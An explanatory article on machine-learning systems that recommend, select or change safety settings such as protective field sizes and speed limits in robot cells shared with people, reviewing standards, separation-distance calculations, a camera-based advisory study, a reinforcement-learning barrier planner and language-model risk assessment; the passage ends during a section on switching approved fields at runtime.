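# AI-defined safety settings in workplaces shared by people and robots: hazards, validation and occupational safety rules

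## What is a safety configuration, and who sets it today?

For most of their history, industrial robots worked behind fences, and a switch on the gate stopped the robot when somebody went in. Many now work in a shared cell, a space that people also use, either at the same time or in turn. OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, cites a 2024 survey in which 10% of respondents in European industry reported such robots at their workplace. It adds that in most of these installations, robot and worker still do separate jobs side by side.

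Protecting people in a shared cell depends on hardware, such as scanners and brakes, and on settings in the control software: how close a person may come before the robot stops, how fast the arm may move, how hard it may press, and which safeguards are active during each task. These settings make up the cell's safety configuration. Today engineers choose them, usually once, before production starts. Machine-learning systems have begun to propose such settings, and researchers have built some that change them while the robot runs. An AI-defined safety configuration is one that a machine-learning component has proposed, selected or changed.

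### A robot, a lathe and a worker

In a cell where a robot tends a lathe, for example, a worker places metal blanks in a fixture on a table. The robot puts each blank into the lathe and later returns the finished part to the table for the worker to remove. Placing workpieces, fixtures or tools in the cell, or removing them, is called loading. In this cell, loading brings the worker within reach of the arm many times a shift. A laser scanner near the floor monitors the area around the robot. The robot stops when the scanner detects a person in the inner area, called the protective field, and slows down when it detects a person in the surrounding warning field.

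The full configuration of this cell might look as follows. The figures are illustrative except for 0.25 m/s and 140 N, which are upper limits from published standards and guidance.

| Setting | Value in the lathe cell | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Protective field | 1.51 m around the robot | Where a person's presence stops the robot |
| Warning field | From there out to 2.51 m | Where a person's presence slows it |
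| Speed limit, automatic mode | 1 m/s | The fastest point of the arm or tool |
| Speed limit, manual mode | 0.25 m/s | Movement while a technician stands close by |
| Force and pressure limits | Not in use; 140 N for a trapped hand if the cell permitted contact | How hard the robot may press on a person |
| Space limits | No movement above chest height on the table side | Which parts of the body the arm can reach |
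| Tool centre point and payload | 150 mm gripper, 3 kg with a blank | The controller's calculation of speed, force and braking |
| Active safeguards in each task | Scanner always on; light curtain at the table suspended while the robot reaches through | Which detectors can stop the robot at a given moment |
| Operating modes | Automatic and manual, with a key or code to switch | Which of the limits above apply |
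| Stop and restart | Monitored standstill; a reset button outside the field | How motion ends and resumes |

Some safety settings look like ordinary production data. The tool centre point is the position of the tool's working tip relative to the arm, and a programmer needs it to place a workpiece accurately. But the controller also uses it to calculate the tip's speed. If somebody fits a longer gripper without updating this value, the controller can underestimate that speed and allow the tip to exceed its limit.

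The worker can load a blank only because of monitored standstill, during which the motors keep their power and the control system continuously checks that the arm does not move.

### Keeping a distance, or permitting contact

The lathe cell relies on speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot so that it cannot reach a person while moving dangerously. The principle predates the current wave of machine learning. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012), from the US standards institute NIST, described a prototype in which laser scanners measured the position and velocity of people. The system used an equation to calculate the safe distance for the robot's current speed, then sent a stop or restart command accordingly.

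Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person, provided that the force and pressure of the contact stay below injury thresholds. People and robots can then work much closer together, but the robot has to move slowly, carry light loads and have rounded edges. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes large, angular and heavy workpieces as unsuitable for this method. Metal blanks with sharp edges would also be a poor choice, because a sharp edge concentrates the force on a small patch of skin.

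The thresholds depend on the part of the body. When the robot clamps a hand, DGUV's table allows a force of up to 140 N, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and a maximum peak pressure of 190 to 300 N/cm², depending on the spot on the hand. For the face, the limits are 65 N and 110 N/cm². A brief knock that the person can recoil from may reach twice the clamping values, except at the head.

The pressure limits come from tests in which researchers pressed on 100 volunteers until pressure turned into pain. They are set at the third quartile of the results, so about three people in four would already feel some pain at the limit. The force limits come from a review of 180 literature sources and are meant to stay below the lowest grade of a standard injury scale. The factor of two for brief knocks was estimated from older literature. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, later experiments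 have measured limits for dynamic impacts directly, and the standards committees have the results for their next revision.

To apply the limits, a tester lets the robot strike or clamp a fixed measuring device whose spring and padding imitate the relevant body part. Both force and pressure must stay within their limits. If either is too high, the integrator lowers the force setting and the speed. If the pressure is still too high, the tool needs a new shape. Some values in such a configuration therefore come from measuring one tool and one movement, and are of little use for predicting whether a different tool or movement would meet the limits.

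The rules for both principles are in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 the finished cell. ISO (2016) first covered shared work in a separate supplement, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and ISO (2025) included most of it in the revised Part 2. For speed and separation monitoring, anyone who claims conformity must follow an annex on calculating the separation distance. For power and force limiting, the integrator must assess each possible contact, but the table of contact limits and the validation procedure are in annexes that are formally guidance. The supplement is still on sale with the status "to be revised", and researchers still design to it.

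The 2025 revision also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the ground that only an application can be collaborative. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can be dangerous with a blade. For European manufacturers, the revision gained legal weight in September 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive.

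### How large the field must be

Suppose the worker walks straight at the robot while the robot moves straight at the worker. The protective field has to be large enough for the arm to stand still before the two meet. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give the minimum radius as

R = v·t + h·(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

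where

- v is the speed of the fastest point of the robot;
- t is the reaction time of the safety chain, from the scanner through the controller to the moment the brakes engage;
- h is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 m/s, a walking pace that the standard ISO 13855 prescribes;
- a is the deceleration of the robot under braking, which the formula treats as constant;
- C is an allowance for the scanner's measuring error and for how far a body can intrude before the scanner detects it.

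The formula adds the distances the robot and the person cover while the robot stops. During the reaction time, the robot continues at full speed and covers v·t. It then brakes for v/a seconds at an average of half that speed and covers another v²/(2a). The person keeps walking through both phases and covers h·(t + v/a).

With a reaction time of 0.1 s, a deceleration of 2 m/s² and an allowance of 0.2 m, the distances in metres come out like this:

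| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, before braking | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Robot, while braking | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Person walking | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Allowance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Minimum radius R | 1.51 | 0.87 |

The person's walk accounts for most of the radius. The robot's speed also matters a great deal because a faster robot takes longer to stop, which gives the person more time to walk. Even a robot that barely moves needs a radius of 0.36 m. The method is limited by its assumption that the person is walking. If somebody ran at 3 m/s, the faster robot would need a radius of 2.35 m.

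Engineers can also use the formula in reverse, to find the speed that a given field permits. If the lathe cell has room for a field of only 1.2 m, the robot must slow to about 0.77 m/s. To keep moving at 1 m/s, it would have to brake at 2.8 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². Bajrami and colleagues point out that this may be impossible with a heavy load, because the drive train and the grip on the workpiece limit how hard the arm can brake.

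A large field can stop the robot unnecessarily. If the edge of an aisle is 1.4 m from the robot, the 1.51 m field covers an 11 cm strip of the aisle. Anyone who cuts the corner there stops the robot, even though they are only passing by. Each stop takes up time for braking, restarting and getting back up to speed. With a 1.2 m field, the same people would only slow the robot down.

The warning field determines how much a person slows the robot. In the cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the robot's speed rises linearly with the person's distance, from zero at the edge of the protective field to full speed at the outer edge of the warning field. In the lathe cell, a person 2.01 m away, halfway between the two edges, would halve the robot's speed. More elaborate rules exist, but a linear rule is practical because a safety assessor can follow it during the acceptance test.

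The most productive field is not necessarily the smallest or the largest one permitted. The best choice depends on how many people pass the cell who don't work there, and nobody knows that number when the cell first goes into service. Engineers usually assume the worst case and don't revisit the setting. Learning systems can help here by recording the traffic for some weeks and calculating how much production would have been lost with each field.

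### Reliable enforcement

A well-chosen radius does not protect people if the scanner fails or the stop signal never arrives. Standards therefore single out safety functions, which are machine functions whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury. Examples include stopping when a person enters the protective field and monitoring the speed limit. Closing the gripper on a blank is not normally a safety function, unless a falling blank could hurt someone.

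ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, defines five performance levels, from a to e, for how reliably a safety function must work. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Level d, the usual one for robots, allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. At the weaker end, a cell running day and night would average one dangerous failure in about 114 years. The standard also sorts control circuits into categories by their structure. Robots commonly have category 3 circuits, in which no single fault disables the safety function, typically because a second channel can still stop the machine.

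The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d and category 3 for almost all safety functions. Matthias Umbreit, a member of the standards committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the 2025 edition largely replaces this rule with a list of safety functions, each with its own default level: c for the emergency stop, d for the protective stop that a scanner triggers, and d for the monitoring of reduced speed. A designer may depart from a default but must justify the change with a more thorough risk assessment and the accompanying documentation. Very weak robots, which now have their own class, usually need only level b.

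A performance level grades how reliably the cell enforces a value, not whether the value is right. If an engineer enters a radius of 1.2 m where the robot's speed requires 1.51 m, a level d scanner will enforce the wrong radius as reliably as it would the right one. Today the safeguard against such errors is the procedure people follow to choose and check the values. A learning system that chooses the values takes over part of that procedure.

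### From the integrator to the employer

That procedure begins with the integrator, the company that combines robot, tools and safeguards into a working cell. In Europe, a robot arm on its own counts as partly completed machinery, so Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, assigns responsibility for the completed machine to the integrator. Even if the arm came with all its certificates, the integrator still has to make the main safety decisions.

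The integrator's central task is risk assessment, which means identifying what could hurt whom, judging how severe and how likely the harm is, and reducing the risk until it is acceptable. *Methods for considering safety in design of robotics applications featuring human-robot collaboration* (Saenz, Behrens and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the process with a case from the car industry, in which a robot lifts 7 kg steel brackets out of a pallet. The designer draws a layout and estimates the cycle time from a spreadsheet of robot speeds. Because the brackets have sharp edges, the designer rules out contact between the robot and the person and chooses speed and separation monitoring. The designer then lists every task, assigns each one to the robot or the person, and fixes the limits of the system, which are the robot's workspace, positions, speeds and payloads.

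The designer and a safety expert only then go through the tasks step by step and look for hazards. If a risk is too high, they add safeguards or change the process. If the design still falls short, the designer starts over. In the worst case, the safety expert first sees the plan when it is nearly finished.

Choosing a safety configuration takes judgment, and two competent engineers could well choose different ones for the same lathe. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German integrators in which 43.8% of all reported implementation problems related directly to the risk assessment, which the respondents found slow and largely subjective.

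The next step is commissioning, which covers the installation, testing and acceptance of the cell before production starts or resumes. The 2025 standard has a separate clause on verifying the parameter settings of safety functions. In the lathe cell, a tester might measure how long the arm takes to stop from 1 m/s with the heaviest blank in its gripper, put the result into the formula, and compare the calculated radius with the one stored in the scanner. Every field the cell will use has to pass such a test, so integrators settle on one or a few and do not change them.

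After acceptance, the cell passes to the employer, who has separate duties. According to DGUV, employers in Germany must carry out and document a risk assessment of the workplace itself and have the cell inspected regularly, which DGUV takes to mean once a year. ISO 10218 is less useful to employers because it mainly addresses those who design and build. The American edition adds a Part 3 for users, which The Robot Report dates to October 2025. Robotics & Automation News (2026) explains that this part is needed because risks often arise less from the robot itself than from how people use, reconfigure and maintain it over time.

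Factories constantly reconfigure their cells, which means changing the task, layout, tool, program or safety settings. Access controls partly determine who may do this. DGUV expects a lockable mode switch or an access code, and nobody should be able to alter the safety limits in a way that creates a hazard. According to KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023), an article from Germany's commission for workplace safety in standardisation, the parts of the control system that can change safety settings should generally meet the second security level in the IEC 62443 standards to protect against intruders. OSHwiki advises employers to agree in advance who may program, operate and maintain the robot. In a well-run lathe cell, the worker who loads blanks can stop and reset the robot but cannot change the field sizes, which require a code held by a safety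 engineer or the integrator.

Changing an accepted configuration calls for a renewed risk assessment as well as the code. In cells that permit contact between people and robots, DGUV also asks for new force and pressure measurements, even after a change of program or parts. Both companies that let Bajrami and colleagues try a learning system in a working cell were reluctant to modify a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test. The work of reassessing and measuring again protects people against careless changes, but it also keeps mediocre configurations in place for years.

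### How much a learning system may decide

Machine learning can enter this procedure with three degrees of authority.

An advisory system has the least authority, because it only recommends settings. It may observe the lathe cell for some weeks and recommend a field of 1.2 m, but a person must review the recommendation and commission it in the ordinary way before it takes effect. Bajrami and colleagues built a system of this type. They argue that an error in its camera software can make the recommendation worse but cannot make the cell less safe, because the camera unit has no connection to the safety circuit. The argument holds as long as the reviewer would notice a bad recommendation.

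A system with more authority selects among configurations that people have already approved. The lathe cell might have one field for heavy blanks and another for light ones, both tested at commissioning, and software would switch between them during the shift. Switching during operation is called runtime selection. Robot arms on mobile platforms already commonly change field sets as they move between workstations, but using a learned model to decide when to switch would be new.

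Engineers could disagree about how strictly to treat that decision. According to KAN's article on the draft standard, selecting an operating mode is not a safety function; only activating it is. OSHwiki, however, treats the switch between autonomous and collaborative operation as safety-critical. The stricter view seems to suit a learned selector better, since no person is at the switch to notice a wrong choice.

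At the far end, the system sets values freely while the cell runs. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a step in this direction. Integrators typically hold the robot at one constant speed, low enough for the worst possible collision at the workplace, which lengthens every cycle. The framework instead uses deep learning to locate people in the workspace and raises the speed to the maximum allowed whenever every part of their bodies is far enough away. The robot's speed therefore depends directly on a neural network's estimate of where people's body parts are. NIST's 2012 prototype also adjusted the robot to the people around it, but it used laser measurements and a fixed equation that an engineer could check line by line.

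Bajrami and colleagues expect that adapting a field during operation would require safety-rated perception software and be considerably harder than giving advice. The standards do not yet help much, since according to KAN, the final drafts of the revised ISO 10218 did not support self-developing AI in safety functions.

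## How have learning systems proposed safety settings for an engineer to review?

Many people who plan shared cells would welcome help with the settings. *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), by the German production engineering institute Fraunhofer IPA, reports a survey of 203 automation experts across Europe. Of those who answered the question, 81% wanted a tool that configures safety measures automatically, and 73% wanted one that finds hazards in a 3D model of the cell. They were less enthusiastic about settings that adapt by themselves, in which 44% saw high potential, compared with 59% for predictive maintenance.

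Two research groups have described advisory systems in enough detail to follow step by step. Bajrami and colleagues record how people move around a working cell and recommend a size for its protective field. Novak, Weistroffer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reinforcement Learning for Selection and Parameterization of Appropriate Prevention Measures*, place barriers and speed zones in a simulation before anyone has built the cell. Other researchers have tried using language models for the risk assessment itself, with mixed results.

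### Recording where people walk

The camera system has been a project for some years under the name Robo-Dashcam. Fraunhofer IPA's *50 Jahre Robotik@IPA* (2023) described it as a device that records how people interact with a robot, evaluates the data statistically and proposes improvements to the safety concept.

It consists of a box with one depth camera, which takes a colour image and also measures how far away each point in the image is. The camera delivers 30 images a second at a modest 640 by 480 pixels. Whoever installs it points it at the protective and warning fields and determines its position once, so that the software can convert everything it records into coordinates on the cell's floor plan. The software then processes each image in four steps:

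1. A neural network called Lightweight OpenPose locates up to 18 points on each person's body, such as shoulders and knees. Bajrami and colleagues used the publicly released version and did not retrain it on factory images.
2. A tracking step matches the skeletons in successive images, so that each person keeps the same identity over time. A filter smooths out the jitter.
3. The software reads the distance to each body point and calculates where the point lies in space. Edges and reflective surfaces often spoil the reading, in which case the software takes a valid one from neighbouring pixels.
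4. It projects the skeleton onto the floor to get the person's position.

The system also labels each person as working at the cell or passing through. In the lathe cell, the robot has to stop for a worker who comes to load a blank, whatever the size of the field, but a better choice of field could avoid a stop for a colleague walking past to the canteen.

After several shifts, the software combines the positions into a heatmap of how often people occupied each patch of floor. In both factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, people gathered in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered large parts of the safety zone. The paper does not report how often the camera missed a person or applied the wrong label, although machines and shelves can easily hide someone from a single camera.

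### Choosing among fields that are already safe

An engineer would be making a mistake to shrink the field wherever the heatmap shows that people rarely go, because an accident can happen on a single visit and a few weeks of recording cannot rule that visit out. Bajrami and colleagues avoid this by using the recordings only after they have dealt with the safety distance.

They begin with the field sizes that the layout permits. For each radius, they solve the distance formula for the permitted speed, keeping the standard walking pace of 1.6 m/s. Each candidate therefore pairs a radius with a speed limit and satisfies the formula before the software analyzes any traffic. The recordings are used only to determine which candidate would reduce production the least.

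Using observed behaviour in the distance formula itself would be far more dangerous. If a system recorded people near the lathe cell usually walking at 1 m/s and used that value, the radius for a robot moving at 1 m/s would shrink from 1.51 m to 1.15 m. Someone who then approached at 1.6 m/s could reach the arm before it stopped.

To rank the candidates, the software replays the recorded paths against each field and counts the stops that the field would have caused. All candidates face the same traffic, so an unusually busy shift cannot favour one over another. The software recommends the field with the lowest cost:

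cost = c_s · λ + c_p · (1 − v/v_nom)

where

- λ is the rate of stops that the field would have caused;
- c_s is the time lost in each stop, including the restart and getting back up to speed;
- v is the speed limit that goes with the field, and v_nom is the robot's normal speed;
- c_p is the cost of running below normal speed, also expressed as lost time.

To illustrate how this might work for the lathe cell, we use invented traffic figures and assume that each stop causes an 8-second delay and that c_p is 600 seconds per hour.

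| Field radius | Speed limit | Time lost to low speed, per hour | Stops per hour, busy aisle | Total lost, busy aisle | Stops per hour, quiet aisle | Total lost, quiet aisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 m | 0.50 m/s | 300 s | 4 | 332 s | 4 | 332 s |
| 1.20 m | 0.77 m/s | 138 s | 6 | 186 s | 5 | 178 s |
| 1.51 m | 1.00 m/s | 0 s | 30 | 240 s | 8 | 64 s |

Next to a busy aisle, the robot loses the least time with the middle field. Next to a quiet aisle, it loses the least time with the largest field, by a wide margin, because it can run at full speed and few people interrupt it.

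However, the cost function omits the time the robot spends slowed down while somebody stands in the warning field. It counts only stops and the lower speed limit. With the 1.2 m field and a warning field one metre wide, a person who cuts the corner 1.4 m from the robot no longer stops it, but does slow it to a fifth of its speed limit. The formula counts no loss for this slowdown, so it may underestimate the cost of the smaller fields.

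The replay also assumes that people would walk the same paths if the field changed. Regular staff learn how close they can get before the robot stops, and may keep just outside that limit. If the limit moves closer to the robot, some of them will probably move closer too and cause stops that the replay did not count. Like the omission in the cost function, this could make the recommended field less productive than predicted, but it wouldn't shorten the distance that the formula requires.

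### What the factory tests found

Bajrami and colleagues tested the system in a laboratory and then in two production cells at two companies. For one of these cells, the system recommended cutting the safety distance by about 17%, from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. If the field kept its shape, it would cover about a third less floor.

If the old field was larger than the robot's speed required, the company could shrink it without changing the robot's speed or braking. If the field matched the speed exactly, the robot would have to slow down or brake harder. With the lathe cell's reaction time, braking and allowance, the permitted speed would fall from 1.16 m/s to 0.95 m/s, and any gain in production would have to come from fewer interruptions. It is unclear from the text which case applied.

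The paper also reports that productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells during the test period. This is its most weakly supported result, because the paper never states that either company used a new field during the test. It describes the field as a proposal that the safety engineer incorporates into the risk assessment "if adopted", and neither company was keen to change an accepted configuration. Some of the wording, however, could suggest that the new fields were in use. Bajrami and colleagues say the gain was measured, and they say it is smaller than the gains from live adaptation in other studies because their method reconfigures the field offline.

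Even then, it would be hard to attribute the gain to the smaller field. The paper doesn't define productivity or give a result for each cell, and it has no baseline period or comparison cell. Output could have risen because the product mix changed, because the workers gained practice, or because they knew a camera was recording them. Non-disclosure agreements keep the underlying data private. Bajrami and colleagues call the values indicative because they come from only two cells. The 9% gain is a reason to run a proper trial, but basing an investment on it would be unwise.

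### Why so few companies took part

Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit a third company. Recruiting each company took a lot of persuasion, and companies were unsure whether data protection rules allowed a camera that tracks people at work. The two that agreed allowed the camera only because it had no influence on the robot or its safety circuit.

Bauernhansl, Huber and Kraus (2025), whose survey of German integrators Bajrami and colleagues cite, had already found a similar reluctance. Of the respondents, 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, and they named ISO/TS 15066 more often than any other standard. Although 66% expected safety-relevant data to help them with the risk assessment, only 32% thought it worthwhile to use such data to reassess a cell already running. Bauernhansl and his co-authors attributed the gap to a lack of convincing practical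 examples and recommended documenting some. Kraus is also an author of the camera paper, so the evidence of demand comes partly from the people developing the product.

Bajrami and colleagues conclude that the method would be most useful before a cell goes into service, when there is no accepted safety concept to change and the company would commission the best field from the start. This is hard to reconcile with their argument elsewhere in the paper that nobody knows the traffic at that stage and that it differed noticeably between two comparable cells. A company could record the aisle before the robot arrives, but people may walk differently past an empty floor than past a moving arm. Alternatively, it could run the cell on trial with a generous field.

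The paper also suggests that a 9% gain is not enough to persuade companies and that the product should also offer, for example, automatic documentation or help with the risk assessment. Fraunhofer IPA's *#5 CARA* describes a link between the camera and CARA, the institute's software for assessing the risks of shared cells. El-Shamouty, Sompura and Jacobs write in *CARA* that the software partly automates the assessment. Its development partner, the car parts supplier DENSO, reported that the software cut the engineering effort for risk analysis and risk reduction by more than 55%. If the figure holds elsewhere, saving engineers' time may be easier to sell than a smaller field.

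### Placing barriers in a simulation

Novak and colleagues start earlier, while the cell is still being designed. They come from the French research organisation CEA, the engineering school Arts et Métiers and INRS, France's national institute for workplace safety. Their system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a score for each and gradually learns which ones lead to a high total. The agent adds protective measures to a simulated workstation until the risk to people is acceptable.

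The simulation divides the robot's programmed movement into frames. For every frame, the agent receives a stack of floor maps as its description of the current state. They show:

- the tables, conveyors and other fixed equipment;
- the floor beneath the robot, and the floor that would be beneath it if it made a safety stop from that moment;
- the barriers placed so far;
- the areas that people can reach, and those that must stay open to them;
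- the level of risk at each point.

The agent also receives the tool's position, the speed zones in force and the actions it has taken in the current sequence. The software uses the manufacturer's charts of stopping times and distances to work out where the robot would stop.

The agent can start defining a physical barrier, such as a fence; a detection barrier, such as a light curtain; or a speed zone, a box-shaped space where the controller limits the tool's speed. A fourth action adds a point to the current measure, so a fence can have any number of corners, and a fifth ends the sequence. Each action can include coordinates or, for a detection barrier, the times it switches on and off.

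The agent decides where the speed zone goes. The software separately calculates the speed limit inside that zone, setting it low enough to reduce the risk at every point on the robot's surface to an acceptable level. As in the camera system, a fixed calculation determines the value that matters most for safety.

That calculation relies on PATRAS, a tool for assessing mechanical risk that Novak and others described in an earlier paper. PATRAS estimates the risk that each point on the robot's surface poses to each part of the body, in every area where people can reasonably be expected. An area may be meant for the operator or for third persons, such as a passer-by. The tool does not assess possible contacts outside these areas.

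After each new barrier, the software recalculates which parts of the floor people can still reach. It works inwards from the edges of the map, passing only through gaps wide enough for a person. An attempt succeeds once every risk has fallen to an acceptable level. If the agent exceeds a maximum number of actions first, the simulation ends the attempt.

### How the agent is scored

Acceptable risk is the condition for finishing, but many layouts could meet it, including a fence around everything. The score steers the agent towards a layout that is also practical. It depends on how each action changes five quantities:

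| Change after an action | Effect on the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between the robot and a person becomes less likely | Raises it | 5.0 |
| The level of risk falls | Raises it | No separate weight |
| People can reach less of the floor | Lowers it | 5.0 |
| The robot's cycle takes longer | Lowers it | 0.1 |
| Speed zones grow, or stay active for longer | Lowers it | 1.0 |

A further coefficient, β, has the value 0.1.

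Novak and colleagues gave the likelihood of contact its own entry because they wanted the agent to keep people and the robot apart where possible, not just soften collisions. They therefore reward the agent twice for measures that prevent contact.

The weights were chosen by hand and adjusted until the agent behaved as expected. Lost floor space has fifty times the weight of added cycle time. The software estimates added time by averaging the slowdown over all frames, so running at half speed for a quarter of the frames would add 0.25. A factory with plenty of space and a tight production schedule would presumably want different weights, and an engineer reviewing the proposal would need to know which weights the agent used.

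Novak and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that limits how far the agent's behaviour changes in each update. They ran 2,500 copies of the simulation in parallel on a graphics processor, and the agent took one action in each copy at every step. At first it chose all types of action with equal probability and scattered its coordinates widely. As its average score rose, it settled on one sequence.

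At the test workstation, a person and a robot work together directly. The agent placed a physical barrier on the robot's right to protect a third person approaching from that side against the robot's wrist. It then added a speed zone that stays active throughout the robot's movement and reduces the remaining collision and crushing risks for the operator and third persons. Slowing the robot for the whole movement might be expected, since the score gives cycle time so little weight.

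The layout is sensible, but an experienced engineer might well have designed it without help. The paper does not compare it with an expert's design or give the resulting cycle time. The simulation covers only collisions and crushing, so it leaves out hazards such as hot workpieces and electrical faults. Nobody built the layout or measured the forces in a real collision.

Novak and colleagues describe their work as a feasibility demonstrator and acknowledge that, at this stage, it resembles ordinary optimisation for a single workstation. They hope to train an agent on many layouts so that it can propose measures for an unfamiliar cell almost immediately. Until someone shows that this works, an engineer designing one cell has little reason to prefer reinforcement learning to a conventional search.

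### Language models and the risk assessment

Before engineers choose field sizes or barriers, they have to list the hazards and decide how reliable each safety function must be. Both tasks involve a lot of text, so language models are obvious candidates for them.

*Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025), from Innotec, a company in the TÜV Austria Group, tested six models on choosing the required performance level from a description of a hazard. Under ISO 13849-1, the choice depends on whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether the person is exposed seldom or often, and whether the person can avoid the harm. In the lathe cell, the robot could crush a hand, which is a serious injury. A worker who loads a blank every ten minutes is exposed often, since the threshold is about once every 15 minutes. The required level is therefore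 d if the worker has a fair chance of pulling the hand away, and e otherwise.

The first set of 100 descriptions used the standard's own vocabulary. With the rules in the prompt, every model chose the right level in at least 92% of cases. Without the rules, the weakest model was right in only 45%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, again without the rules, accuracy ranged from 40% to 99% across models.

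A safety engineer wrote another 100 descriptions in everyday workshop language, with phrases such as "hands inside a nip area during setup". Without the rules, several models were right in only 55% to 60% of these cases. The rules brought the better models back to around 95%. When the prompt also included similar past cases, some models became more accurate but others became less so, and DeepSeek's model was right only 72% of the time.

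When a past case described escape as "scarcely possible", models tended to apply that judgement to the new case and choose too high a level. That wastes money on the control system but doesn't endanger anyone. Models without the rules favoured the two lowest levels and often missed cases that required level c or d, which could leave a cell with a safety function that fails too often. On the first set, they also missed some hazards that required level e.

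Once somebody has answered the three questions, a simple table always gives the right level. The study therefore recommends using the language model to extract the answers from the text, then applying the fixed rules to find the level. This seems right, and it gives a reviewer three short answers to check. The samples were small, written by one engineer, and covered machinery of all kinds rather than robot cells specifically. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

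Finding the hazards is a more open-ended task, and the published results are worse. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) examined HAZOP, a method that the process industry uses to look for dangerous deviations from normal operation. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios the models produced were valid. The safeguards they suggested were mostly procedures rather than changes to the equipment. Relying on procedures would be a serious weakness in a robot cell too, because organisational measures are suitable only for the lower risks, as Novak and colleagues explain.

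The closest work to a shared cell is *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* (Alenjareghi, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026), which covers people and robots taking products apart together. Its framework combines language models with two established methods, one for finding unsafe commands and interactions in the system as a whole and one for identifying the ways each part could fail. The framework has four implemented versions, including one that retrieves information from a structured database built from safety standards. It produces a risk analysis, which an engineer would still have to turn into field sizes and speed limits. There seems to be no published error rate for language models that choose those values directly for a robot cell.

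Some developers have responded by giving the model a narrower task. According to Fraunhofer IKS, asking a model to list hazards produces inconsistently structured answers that are hard to review or trace back to the inputs. The institute's Hazard Identification Tool restricts what the model does and has an engineer check the results at set points in the process.

### What a wrong proposal would cost

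The proposals described here differ a great deal in how easy they are to review.

If the camera in the lathe cell cannot see part of the aisle and misses half the people who walk past, the system may recommend a large field that stops the robot far too often. The reviewer probably won't notice the error, because that would require counting the passers-by again. But the company would lose only some production, and the frequent stops would soon become obvious.

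A mistake in the link between field size and speed is more serious. Bajrami and colleagues' optimiser uses an estimated relation between the two, which the paper plots next to the nominal one. If the estimate is too optimistic, the proposed field will be too small. An engineer could cause the same problem by adopting the smaller field but forgetting the lower speed limit it requires. With the lathe cell's braking values, a robot that needs a field of 1.744 m but has one of 1.435 m could still be moving when a person reaches it. The ordinary stopping test at commissioning can catch both errors, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the camera.

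The simulated layout is harder to check because its safety calculation includes assumptions about where people go. If a cleaner went behind the robot once a week, but the engineer had not marked that area as one where people might be, PATRAS would find no risk there and the agent would have no reason to protect the cleaner. Running PATRAS again would repeat the omission. The distance formula assumes that somebody may approach at any time, so it would still protect the cleaner as long as the scanner covered that side.

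More generally, if a risk model underestimates the risk of an unusual layout, an agent that searches thousands of layouts for ones the model will accept has a good chance of finding it. To catch this, the reviewer would need evidence from outside the simulation, such as force measurements on the real robot or a walk through the cell with the people who load and clean it. If someone finds the mistake at the design stage, before the fence is installed, correcting it may require only a new drawing.

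A reviewer can see when a language model has rated a crushed hand as a slight injury. A missing hazard is much harder to spot, particularly after hours spent discarding invalid scenarios, which made up 63 to 81% of the total in the HAZOP study. One precaution is for the engineer to write a list of hazards before reading the model's, so that the model's list adds to the engineer's thinking without replacing it.

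How well engineers would catch mistakes in the proposed settings remains unknown. Neither Bajrami and colleagues nor Novak and colleagues tested how many deliberate mistakes reviewers would find in a set of proposals.

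## What changes when software alters the settings while people work?

If an advisory system recommends too small a field for the lathe cell, a reviewer or a stopping test can still catch the mistake before anyone is hurt. Runtime selection removes both checks, because the robot acts on the software's chosen setting within a fraction of a second, with people already in the cell.

Software that alters the settings while people work is part of the safety function. If it wrongly permits a higher speed or a smaller field, the risk of injury rises immediately. The camera, the program that interprets its images and the rule that picks the setting must therefore be as reliable as the scanner they replace or control.

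Engineers can let a certified scanner enforce its fixed field and allow the learned software only to slow the robot further. If the software fails, the cell is still as safe as it would be without it. But software that can only slow the robot will rarely save much time. Most of the gain from live adaptation comes from relaxing a limit, which requires safety-rated software.

### Switching between approved fields

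Switching between two approved fields, one for heavy blanks and one for light ones, is the most limited form of runtime selection. Suppose the arm in the lathe cell can brake at 2.8 m/s² with a light blank but only at 2 m/s² with a heavy one. At 1 m/s, it needs a field of about 1.2 m for the light blank and 1.51 m for the heavy one. During production, the scanner receives a signal indicating which blank the robot is holding and monitors the matching field.

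The weak point is the camera's signal. If the camera mistakes a heavy blank for a light one, the scanner will work correctly but monitor a field that is 31 cm too small. If someone then walks straight towards the approaching arm, and measurement error uses up the whole allowance, the arm will still be moving at about 0.35 m/s when it hits them.

Using the large field when the small one would be enough reduces production but not safety, because the large field covers the small one. An engineer can therefore make the large field the default and permit the small one only when a second, simpler measurement, such as the load on the arm's motors, also supports using it.

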